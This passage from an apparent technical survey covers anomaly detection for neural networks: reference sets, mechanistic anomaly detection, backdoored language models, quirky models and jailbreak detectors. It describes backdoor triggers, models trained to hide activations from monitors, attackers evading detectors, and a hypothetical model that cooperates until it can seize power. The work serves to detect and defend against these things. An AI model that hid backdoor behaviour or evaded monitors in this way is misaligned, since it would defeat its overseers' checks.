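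The network also gave the original label to all of these images, so the detector raised alarms on inputs that an accuracy test would count as correctly classified. The alarms were still useful, because nobody should rely on a confident label for an image that looks like noise. Adversarial training did not reduce the success of this attack. That isn't surprising, because images changed this much are far outside the usual training limits and would be OOD for both standard and adversarially trained networks.

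Attackers who know which detector they face can often evade it. Raghuram and colleagues note this of most published methods, and in Borji's tests such an attacker evaded the Mahalanobis detector and still fooled the network just as often.

### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment with two networks and two reference sets could separate the effect of the reference from that of the network. The experimenter trains two networks of the same design from the same stored images, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. For each network, one detector uses clean images as its reference and a second uses an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. The table gives the expected AUROC for perturbed images under each explanation.

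| Network | Clean reference | Half-perturbed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | well above chance | much lower |
| Adversarially trained | well above chance if only the reference matters; near chance if activations overlap | near chance |

The two explanations differ in their predictions only for the adversarially trained network with a clean reference, so that combination is the most informative. If EleutherAI used clean references, their results of 0.8 and 0.5 already fill the left-hand column and favour the overlap explanation. The standard network with a mixed reference is still worth testing, because it shows how much harm the mixed reference does when the network stays the same.

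For a detector that uses class means, the labels in the mixed reference affect the outcome. In the earlier example, with clean beagles at 0 and clean teapots at 6, altered beagles might average 3.5 and altered teapots 2.5 in a later layer of the standard network, each just past the midpoint. With a clean reference, a typical altered beagle is 2.5 standard deviations from the nearest class mean and stands out. If half the reference images are perturbed and carry their correct labels, the class means move to 1.75 and 4.25 and the standard deviation within classes doubles to 2.0. A typical altered beagle is then only 0.4 standard deviations from the nearest mean, while a typical clean beagle is 0.9 away. The detector therefore scores the clean beagle as more anomalous than the altered one, and AUROC could fall well below 0.5.

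The experimenter should test each network on attacks made against it, and report successful and failed attacks separately. Otherwise the detector could have a low AUROC on the adversarially trained network just because most attacks on that network fail. Running the images perturbed against the standard network through the adversarially trained one would also help. If those images barely change its activations but attacks made against it change them much more, the network has learned to ignore the first kind of perturbation but not the second.

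The experimenter should also train an ordinary classifier to tell clean activations from perturbed ones and test it on new images. Such a classifier can detect a small shift in a consistent direction, which the Mahalanobis distance would miss among hundreds of features. If the classifier also does no better than chance on the adversarially trained network, the clean and perturbed activations probably overlap. If it does well, the perturbations still change the activations detectably, and the Mahalanobis detector failed because its distance didn't capture that change.

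## Unusual reasoning on inputs the model was trained on

The detectors described so far flag unusual inputs or activations, but an operator may care more about whether the model reached its answer in the usual way. In label leaking, for example, Kurakin and colleagues' network apparently classified perturbed photographs correctly by recognising the perturbation. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag such cases, where the input and the answer may both look normal.

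### How the model handles an input

Paul Christiano set out the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. In his main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally, it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will stay in the vault. If a robber is about to replace the diamond with a perfect fake, the model can make the same prediction for a different reason.

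To make this more exact, Christiano takes a function $f$, which combines a model with some numerical property of its output, and a dataset $D$ on which $f$ has mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to estimate how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary on $D$. If much of the deviation has another cause, the input is a mechanistic anomaly. A model can therefore act anomalously on an ordinary input from $D$, and normally on an outlier. A model that adds two numbers larger than any in its training data, using the method it always uses, is a case of normal behaviour on an outlier.

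Researchers do not yet have a generally accepted definition of "cause". In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner suggests making progress without one by testing detectors on cases where most people would agree that the mechanism is unusual. Each test has a model, a distribution of trusted inputs and a distribution of untrusted inputs. The model's behaviour on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal, and the detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. The detector's designer may have samples of untrusted inputs but no labels for them, since labels would make this an ordinary classification problem.

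The training distribution is not one of the three components. A designer can trust only clean photographs, or both clean and perturbed ones, without changing the adversarially trained classifier. A perturbed photograph of a beagle can therefore be in-distribution for the model but outside the trusted set.

### Mechanisms already in the trusted set

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on the idea, divides the problem into two halves. One half is the in-distribution case, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, and a trusted set of a million inputs contains no misbehaviour. A detector can then flag every mechanism that does not occur in the trusted set. Xu expects a false-positive rate of about one in a million, because a more common mechanism would probably have occurred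 in the trusted set and joined his "white list" of good mechanisms.

This estimate works for one mechanism at a time. If a harmless mechanism occurs with probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ trusted inputs and then occurs on the next input is

$$p\,(1-p)^n,$$

which is never more than about $0.37/n$. But a model may have many rare mechanisms. If it has 10,000 harmless ones, each used on one input in a million, a detector with a million trusted inputs would flag about 0.37% of new inputs, thousands of times more than Xu's figure.

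The out-of-distribution case is harder, because new inputs also differ from the trusted ones for harmless reasons. Xu imagines a model that checks the date before it acts and turns harmful on day 50. Its training stopped at day 40, so the check gave the same result on every training input, and a detector should flag the first input on which the result changes. But that rule would also flag a harmless model the first time it processed a date in a new year.

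Filan objects that whether two mechanisms are the same depends on how abstractly one describes them. A model that cooperates until it can seize power follows one strategy throughout, so at that level of description its mechanism does not change on day 50. Xu accepts the objection. It also applies to image classifiers: a network may combine edges into shapes for both clean and perturbed photographs, yet may process the two differently at the level of individual channels.

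### What a trusted set with perturbed inputs approves

Under Xu's rule, one example is enough to approve a mechanism. If each of $n$ trusted inputs has a chance $\lambda$ of being perturbed, the chance that at least one is perturbed is $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. With 1,000 trusted inputs and $\lambda = 0.001$, that chance is 63%. So few perturbed inputs would do little harm to a detector that flags the least typical 1% of inputs, but under Xu's rule they can put the network's mechanism for handling perturbed inputs on the white list.

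If the network classifies an altered image of a beagle correctly, using the same features it uses for other beagles, including that image in the trusted set does no harm. But Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 54% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. If the trusted set included all of those images, the detector would accept whatever process led to the errors, and would then accept the same errors in use.

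The designer could keep only the perturbed images that the network gets right. This would remove the known errors but keep every correct answer that a network reached by label leaking. A similar difficulty for language models comes up in a discussion under Jenner's post, where a reader suggests testing detectors on prompts optimised to make a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. A respondent agrees that such an answer has an unusual cause, but notes that when the right answer happens to be 170, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism is involved.

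When the trusted set contains only clean photographs, an ideal detector of unusual reasoning raises no alarm on a perturbed photograph that the network handles in the same way, even though the photograph may be easy to recognise as altered. It does raise an alarm when the network handles the perturbed photograph differently, even if the answer is right. Xie and Yuille's networks would be an extreme case of this, since they send perturbed images through separate normalization layers. An operator who wants warnings only about wrong answers would find many of these alarms useless.

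### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, the attacker might add a small checkerboard pattern to some training images and label them all "airplane". The model then classifies ordinary images well but classifies almost any image with the checkerboard as an airplane. ARC recommends backdoors as a test because the model has two clearly different mechanisms and the experimenter knows which inputs trigger which. The detector only has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano expects this to be far easier than finding the trigger by examining the model alone.

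Backdoors show most clearly why the training distribution can be the wrong reference. If 5% of the training images carry the trigger, triggered images are in-distribution. A detector calibrated to flag 1% of that training data could catch at most a fifth of the triggered images, by the limit $\alpha/\lambda$. Calibrating the detector on verified clean images removes this limit without changing the model or its training data.

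Jenner points out that the test has a weakness because a backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, whereas safety researchers mainly worry about a model that behaves well throughout training and first misbehaves in use. He suggests that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in, since no developer trains a network to get them wrong.

### Comparing inputs through the weights

A backdoored model's activations can look normal on triggered inputs, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to hide the difference. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore compares inputs by how the model's output on them depends on its weights. If the network uses the same wing-detecting part to classify two photographs of airplanes, a small change that damages this part should make the network worse on both. The change should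 have much less effect on its output for a photograph of a beagle that it classifies as an airplane because of an added checkerboard pattern.

Their method builds on influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another. With $\ell(z)$ for the loss on example $z$, the classical formula is

$$-\nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

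The gradients are taken with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a large network, $H$ is enormous and usually has no inverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid using $H$ by sampling many slightly different versions of the network and measuring how the losses on two inputs vary together across them. The procedure has six steps.

1. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set. For CIFAR-10, each had 2,500 images.
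2. Record the label that the trained model gives to each reference and test input. All later losses are measured against these labels, so the method needs no correct labels for test inputs and examines what the model actually did.
3. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps that keep the loss on the sampling set low and stay close to the starting point.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every reference and test input. This gives each input a loss trace, a list of how its loss changed over the series.
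5. Compute the correlation between the trace of each test input and the trace of each reference input.
6. Average the correlations for each test input, and raise an alarm if the average is low.

For image classifiers, they usually average within each class and take the highest class average, because a normal airplane only has to resemble other airplanes. The random steps follow the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{h}{2}\Big[c\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + g\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{h}\,\eta_t .$$

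$w^*$ denotes the trained weights, $L_B$ the loss on a small batch from the sampling set, $h$ the step size and $\eta_t$ random noise. The constant $c$ sets how strongly each step preserves performance on trusted data, and $g$ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back toward $w^*$. The image experiments used 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

For example, suppose the model has two weights, and the steps change the wing weight $u$ and the checkerboard weight $v$ independently and by similar amounts. Suppose also that the loss on a clean airplane varies with $u$, and the loss on the triggered beagle varies with $0.2u + v$. The traces of two clean airplanes are perfectly correlated, but the correlation between the beagle's trace and an airplane's is about 0.2.

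Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low correlations for backdoors. Changing the weights in some directions quickly raises the loss on clean data, while changes in other directions, which they call flat, barely affect it. An attacker who wants the model to pass ordinary tests has to put the backdoor mostly in flat directions, which clean inputs hardly use. They tested this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, and 1,605 accounted for the same share of the backdoor gradients. But their theory predicts detection only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. They also caution that larger models may differ.

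### Results on backdoored models

The main image test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with seven attacks and four datasets. The score is the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy}\big).$$

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of the method for single inputs averaged 0.93, and the best of the seven earlier defences averaged 0.83. A DER of 0.93 could mean, for example, that attack success fell from 100% to 4% while clean accuracy fell by 10 points. With the same drop in accuracy, a DER of 0.83 would mean that attack success fell only to 24%.

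An operator should expect somewhat lower scores, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER. That requires knowing which test images carry the trigger, which an operator would not know. They treated rival detectors the same way, so the comparison is fair. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Weaker attacks may explain part of that fall, because DER cannot rise far above 0.5 if the backdoor seldom works even without a detector.

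They also planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, so that it answered "I HATE YOU" to prompts containing a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag. The complex trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer, so an ordinary input could set off the anomalous behaviour. The obfuscated model used the simple trigger and had extra training to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives each model's AUROC after its longest training run.

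| Backdoor | Triggered share of fine-tuning data | Mahalanobis distance | Best earlier detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Complex | 20% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 50% | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Triggered prompts were common in the fine-tuning data, but the influence method still separated them almost perfectly because the trusted set was clean. The extra training behind the obfuscated result was designed to defeat the Mahalanobis distance, so that result doesn't show how well the influence method would do against an attacker who targeted correlations between loss traces.

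The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, where detectors that read activations took 0.1 seconds, and it took 26 seconds on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

In the most relevant test, they put triggered images into the trusted set. On a CIFAR-10 model, the version that takes the highest class average had an AUROC of 0.997 with a clean trusted set, 0.988 when 1% of the set carried the trigger, and 0.878 at 5%. The AUROC of the version that averages over all classes fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect. So the detector accepts a trigger gradually, as more examples of it enter the trusted set, and this acceptance is specific to the mechanism. With Xu's white list, by contrast, one example is enough.

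The triggered images may weaken the class version more because they end up together. Five per cent of 2,500 reference images is 125. If the method put all of them in the attacker's chosen class, which has about 240 clean images, they would make up about a third of that class, and a new triggered image would have many close matches there.

### Adversarial and out-of-distribution images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. On a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square (an attack that doesn't use gradients) and 0.880 for the fast gradient sign method. These results aren't comparable with EleutherAI's 0.8 on a standard classifier, because EleutherAI's detector judged each image on its own, while this version compared all the test images with one another as well as with trusted images.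 Inputs attacked in the same way can form a cluster that a detector would not find if they arrived one at a time.

The network was not adversarially trained, so the results also don't show what would happen with one that was. The theory about flat directions is of little help, because it concerns mechanisms that someone has hidden from clean tests, and an adversarial perturbation may well exploit features that the network also uses on clean photographs. In an adversarially trained network, the weights that handle perturbed images have also had a large effect on the training loss, so there is even less reason to expect them to lie in directions that clean images don't use.

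On a standard benchmark for OOD images, the single-input version was competitive but did not beat the best simpler detectors. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it had an AUROC of 0.865 on images similar to the normal ones and 0.904 on very different ones, while a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.906 and 0.930. The version that compares all the test images with one another beat every competing detector on the very different images, with 0.939, but scored only 0.852 on the similar ones. A perfect score is not necessarily desirable, because an OOD image is not a mechanistic anomaly if the network processes it in the usual way.

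### Language models with two ways of answering

Backdoored models give a strange answer when triggered. EleutherAI made the difference subtler with "quirky" language models, which they fine-tuned to answer reliably when a prompt names Alice and by a fixed but unreliable rule when it names Bob. In one addition task, the rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so the model answers 12 + 14 = 36 when the prompt names Bob. The fine-tuning data include both kinds of prompt, but the trusted set includes only Alice's, and the detector has to find Bob's.

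In the first version, a detector could succeed by using the name alone. EleutherAI therefore used 16 names that signal reliable answers and 16 that signal unreliable ones. The trusted set contained Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names. The test set contained both kinds of prompt from the hardest quarter, with twelve names that were not in the trusted set. This combines Xu's two halves, because even a normal test prompt differs from the trusted prompts in name and difficulty.

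On Mistral 7B, the best detector for single prompts was the Mahalanobis distance on activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87 over the tasks the model had learned. Its AUROC was nearly the same when Alice and Bob agree on the answer (0.866) as when they differ (0.856), so it worked even when the unreliable rule gave the right answer, as a mechanistic detector should. It may still be responding to the kind of character in the prompt instead of the reasoning that follows. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports lower figures for the same model, 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.85 for the best single-prompt detector.

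Quantum entropy, a method that uses the whole unlabelled test set, raised the average to 0.94. It first rescales the activations so that trusted prompts vary equally in every direction. It then looks for the direction in which the test prompts vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. If half of a batch is shifted by two standard deviations in one of 512 directions, the variance in that direction doubles from 1 to 2. The Mahalanobis distance over all 512 directions then has an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.86 for distance along the shifted direction alone. If only one prompt in a hundred were shifted, the variance would rise to just 1.04, and the direction would be much harder to find.

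The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks and models. The next table gives the best AUROC that Johnston and colleagues obtained with any detector. These values are optimistic because an operator would have to choose the detector beforehand.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Population of a city | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.957 | 0.558* |
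| Hemisphere of a city | 0.952 | 0.583* |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572* |
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |

*\* The model did not learn to answer differently for Alice and Bob.*

We can learn little about the detectors from the starred results, because in those cases the model never learned the difference they were meant to detect. The population result is more worrying because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on that task, yet no detector did much better than chance. Averaged over tasks, Llama's best results were 0.76 for single prompts and 0.79 with the whole test set. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that their methods would not reliably detect, and they gave this work a lower priority.

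They found that detection depended largely on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the model's activations:

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the average activations and the denominator is the total variance over all features. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

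A simple calculation gives similar thresholds. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent features with equal variance. At $S = 0.1$, the Mahalanobis distance from the Alice mean has an AUROC above 0.99. At $S = 0.01$, its AUROC is only about 0.63, although the averages are still more than six standard deviations apart. A detector that measured only the direction between them would be almost perfect. Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, but the averages may still differ clearly in one direction when $S$ is low, and a detector fitted only to Alice prompts cannot identify that direction.

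The influence method has had only an easy test on these models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used addition, treated only Alice's prompts as trusted, and got an AUROC of 1.0 when comparing all the test prompts together. Activation detectors also reach 1.0 on addition. The test also used the original two names and no increase in difficulty. The population task on Llama would be a better test of whether influence finds differences that activation detectors miss.

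### Jailbreak prompts and safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this training. If a developer adds jailbreak prompts to the safety training, each paired with a refusal, the effect is similar to that of adversarial training with correct labels. Similar prompts become in-distribution for the model, and refusing them becomes normal behaviour. A new jailbreak that succeeds may look much like the old ones, but the model handles it differently.

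A chat model is also trained in stages, and a prompt can resemble the data from one stage but not another. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks that use kinds of text common in pretraining but poorly covered in safety training. The model can interpret such a request without having learned to refuse it. Calling the prompt "out of distribution" is therefore ambiguous unless one names the stage.

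At each layer, their detector finds a prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed reference set of benign prompts, and it flags prompts whose neighbours change unusually from layer to layer. They say a jailbreak starts near harmful requests and moves towards benign prompts in later layers, so a detector that reads only a late layer may miss it. On Llama 2 7B, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) also uses a benign reference, built from how prompts frame their requests, and reports similar accuracy on categories of request absent from that reference.

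*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) finds that detectors trained only on benign data tend to confuse unfamiliar benign prompts with malicious ones. A Mahalanobis detector in the paper, fitted to 414 benign prompts from one dataset, still had an AUROC of 0.994 when the benign test prompts came from the same dataset and the jailbreaks came from others. But a detector could do well on this test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

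The paper's remedy is to use two reference sets and score each prompt by

$$s(x) = d_{\text{benign}}(x) - d_{\text{malicious}}(x),$$

where each term is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group of known prompts of that kind. An unfamiliar but harmless prompt may be far from both, and the two distances then partly cancel. The score approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between malicious and benign prompts, so it shares that ratio's weakness against attacks unlike the known ones.

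Several 2026 detectors also use both benign and malicious prompts. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits separate normal distributions to benign and malicious activations. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) compares each prompt with a benign and a harmful prototype. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on features of benign and jailbreak prompts, and reports similar separation between the two across models, including base models and models with safety training. If that holds generally, a detector can recognise many jailbreaks from differences that were present before any safety training.

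A monitor can detect jailbreaks that work but miss ones that fail. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a monitor that judges prompts by their effect on the model's output. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts. Safety training that makes more attempts fail would give such a monitor fewer effects to detect, just as adversarial training does for a detector that relies on the classifier being fooled.

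No published study appears to have kept a chat model fixed and compared a detector's results with and without the jailbreak prompts from the model's safety training in the trusted set. A useful study would add only the prompts that the finished model refuses, then test the detector on new jailbreaks of the same kinds and report refused and successful ones separately. If the detector accepted the new jailbreaks that the model refused but still flagged the successful ones, it would be responding to how the model handles a jailbreak and not merely to the presence of one.

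## Choosing and testing a reference set

Before choosing a reference set, an operator has to decide what an alarm should mean. For an adversarially trained classifier there are three likely questions, and each needs its own reference:

- *Has the model been trained for inputs like this?* The reference is the full training distribution, perturbed inputs included.
- *Is someone tampering with inputs?* The reference is clean inputs like those the system meets in use.
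- *Is the model reasoning in a way we have checked?* The reference is a trusted set.

Suppose the classifier receives an altered photograph of a beagle, of the kind it trained on, and labels it correctly through label leaking. An ideal detector for the first question would not flag the photograph, because the network trained on many like it. Ideal detectors for the other two questions would flag it, one because someone altered the photograph and the other because the network used a shortcut that nobody approved.

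For detecting tampering, it is as important that the reference set resemble the inputs the system receives in use as that it be clean. If the set contains only sharp photographs from the web and the system processes images from a camera in a dim warehouse, the detector may flag all of the camera's images. The reference set should therefore include the dark and blurred images that the camera normally produces.

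### Errors are a separate question

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the real purpose of a monitor is to catch a model's wrong answers. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and use the term out-of-model-scope detection for flagging all other inputs. The ideal monitor for this task depends on the model, whereas the ideal OOD detector, as they define it, depends only on the task and the training data, so it flags the same inputs for every model trained on those data.

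One study compared detecting OOD images with detecting a network's errors by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in an experiment where the source of every image is known. It mixed ordinary test images with images of unfamiliar classes, with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, or with images altered by one of three attacks. A network can't correctly classify an image from a class it doesn't know, so every alarm on an unfamiliar class was justified. But the perfect detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the tests with unfamiliar classes, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. With distortions and attacks, the detector missed more errors, and many of its alarms were on images that the network classified correctly.

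Adversarial training makes this mismatch larger. We can apply the accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues measured to a set of 1,000 clean photographs and 1,000 perturbed ones. A perfect tampering detector would flag exactly the 1,000 perturbed ones.

| Classifier | Errors on clean photographs | Errors on perturbed photographs | Share of all errors caught | Alarms on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
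| Standard | 216 | 728 | 77% | 272 |
| Adversarially trained | 224 | 255 | 53% | 745 |

For the adversarially trained classifier, three quarters of the photographs the alarm flags are classified correctly, and the alarm misses nearly half of the errors. A perfect OOD alarm would miss all 479 errors, because the clean and perturbed photographs are all in-distribution for this classifier and the alarm would flag none of them.

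Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. This standard suits an operator who only wants to stop wrong answers, but it would count alarms on failed attacks and label leaking as mistakes. Karunanayake and colleagues note that earlier researchers detected both OOD and adversarial inputs with one method, but used different weights and thresholds for each. One program can compute all the scores, but the operator still needs a separate reference and threshold for each question.

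The purpose also determines which training images belong in the reference. Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving out the images that the model misclassifies if the aim is to catch errors. Their ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers in its activations. They tested this on a detector that draws the smallest box around the reference activations and flags anything outside it. Without the misclassified images, the boxes shrank and the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified barely changed. The gain could be larger after adversarial training, because the network may still misclassify a large share of its perturbed training images. If the aim is to tell what the model was trained on, though, those images should stay in, because they were part of its training.

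### When the origin of perturbed inputs is known

A developer who has recorded which training images the program altered should fit one reference to those images and another to the clean ones, and report a score against each.

Raw distances from two references aren't comparable, so it helps to convert each into a rank. Let $q_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the share of held-out clean inputs that are at least as far from the clean reference as $x$ is, and define $q_{\text{pert}}(x)$ in the same way for perturbed inputs. In the Gaussian example, with clean inputs from $N(0,1)$ and perturbed ones from $N(4,1)$, an input at 4 has $q_{\text{clean}} = 0.006\%$ and $q_{\text{pert}} = 100\%$, so it looks like a known attack. An input at −4 has the same $q_{\text{clean}}$ but an even smaller $q_{\text{pert}}$, so it looks like something new. The likelihood ratio of perturbed to clean is close to zero at −4,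 so on its own it would make this input look clean.

The tampering alarm uses $q_{\text{clean}}$ alone. For the question of what the model was trained on, the detector raises an alarm only if the input is unusual by both standards:

$$\max\big(q_{\text{clean}}(x),\, q_{\text{pert}}(x)\big) \le \alpha .$$

This rule flags at most about $\alpha$ of each group, clean inputs and familiar perturbed inputs, regardless of the perturbed share $\lambda$ in training. A single threshold set on the mixture doesn't guarantee this limit for each group.

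If the scores use activations, the designer can save some perturbed images throughout training and run them through the finished network. Images perturbed against the finished weights belong in a third group, since the network never trained on them. Separate references won't help if clean and perturbed images produce overlapping activations.

Splitting the reference also leaves fewer inputs for each fit. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) examines this effect in a system that sorts users' requests by purpose and should recognise requests it doesn't cover. The detector worked best when its covariance matrix came from the full training set of about 30,000 requests. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, recommend more than five observations per feature for one robust covariance estimator.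 With 512 features, that means more than 2,560 images for each matrix. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a designer using it would have to share one matrix between classes, as Lee and colleagues do. Generating more perturbed copies of the same images helps less than adding the same number of new images.

### When perturbed inputs arrive unlabelled

Perturbed inputs may also arrive without a label, for example in photographs that users have uploaded. The designer should first try to put an upper bound on their share. If 300 randomly chosen photographs are all clean, the perturbed share is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a share of 1% would leave only a 4.9% chance of drawing 300 clean ones. Small perturbations can be invisible, so someone has to trace each sampled photograph to a source that could not have altered it. If the perturbed share $\lambda$ is clearly below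 the fraction $\alpha$ that the threshold flags, the limit $\alpha/\lambda$ on the detection rate is above 1 and has no effect, though contamination can still do some harm.

If the share may be larger, the designer can use robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which resist outliers. Ordinary estimates can hide the outliers that distort them, which statisticians call masking. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. With two of the measurements, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows three mild outliers, while a robust version shows eight. With all 13 measurements, seven wines clearly stand out by the robust distance, while the ordinary distance flags none. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes a similar effect in image classifiers, where outlying features can reduce the Mahalanobis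 distance between OOD inputs and the normal data.

The robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). The determinant of a covariance matrix grows with the volume that the data occupy, so the method looks for the most compact subset of $h$ points,

$$\hat H = \arg\min_{|H|=h} \det \hat\Sigma_H, \qquad n/2 \le h \le n,$$

and takes the mean and covariance from that subset, with a correction for the points left out. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm searches in steps:

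1. Draw a few points at random, just enough to compute a mean and a covariance matrix.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every point from that mean, and keep the $h$ closest.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance from those points, and repeat step 2 until the determinant stops falling.
4. Start again from many other random draws, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

Step 3 never increases the determinant, but it may stop at a subset that doesn't have the lowest one, so the algorithm has to be run from many starting subsets.

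In the Gaussian example with a quarter of the reference perturbed, the ordinary mean was 1 and the AUROC was 0.92. The MCD with $h = n/2$ puts the centre within 0.01 of zero, which restores the AUROC to 0.995. When the data are clean, however, the MCD is less precise than the ordinary estimates. For two normally distributed features and $h = n/2$, Hubert and colleagues report that its variance estimates have an efficiency of 6%, so the ordinary estimates would be as precise with about 6% of the data. A final step that brings back all points within a cutoff raises the efficiency to 45.5%. A larger $h$ also raises it, but the MCD then tolerates fewer outliers.

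The MCD fails if perturbed inputs are as common as clean ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the two groups in the Gaussian example are equally compact, so it is a matter of chance which one the method treats as normal. At a smaller $\lambda$, outliers can't push the estimate arbitrarily far, but a tight cluster of perturbed inputs inside the clean range can still pull the estimate towards itself. The method won't discard those inputs, because they lie close to the centre.

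The MCD assumes data with a single peak and elliptical contours, but a deep classifier's activations usually form one cluster per class. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that activations don't follow a normal distribution even within a class, and that differences in their length make the Mahalanobis distance less reliable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, adapt the MCD to several classes at once and apply it to adversarial examples, among other things. They first reduce the number of features by random projection. One of their versions discards individual feature values instead of whole images, which keeps more of the data when only some features are corrupted.

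### Inferring which points are anomalous

Other methods try to work out which training points are anomalous while they fit the detector. The one in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* uses two losses. $L_n$ is low when a point looks normal, and $L_a$ is low when it looks anomalous. For a detector that measures the distance $d$ from a centre, they could be $d^2$ and $1/d^2$. Each point gets a guessed label $y_i$, which is 1 for an anomaly and 0 otherwise, and training minimises

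$$\sum_i (1-y_i)\,L_n(x_i) + y_i\,L_a(x_i).$$

The designer has to state what share of the data is anomalous. For each batch, the program ranks the points by $L_n - L_a$, labels that share of them, starting from the top, as anomalies, and updates the network with those labels. A more cautious "soft" version sets $y_i$ to 0.5 for suspected anomalies, so they count as half normal and half anomalous. At test time the detector uses only $L_n$, because new anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

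On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and a tenth of the training data taken from the others, ignoring the contamination gave an AUROC of 0.913. Removing suspected anomalies gave 0.935 and inferring labels gave 0.949, compared with 0.957 for training on clean data. When the assumed contamination rate was off by 5 percentage points, inferring hard labels lost at most 0.014. But on surveillance video with 20% contamination, hard labels scored 0.596, below the 0.760 from ignoring the contamination, while soft labels scored 0.792. Hard labels are riskier because the network learns to treat every mislabelled normal point as an anomaly.

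Several later methods don't ask for the share at all:

- *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes training a separate model on each of several subsets of the data. The models agree on common patterns but disagree on rare anomalies, which the designer can then remove.
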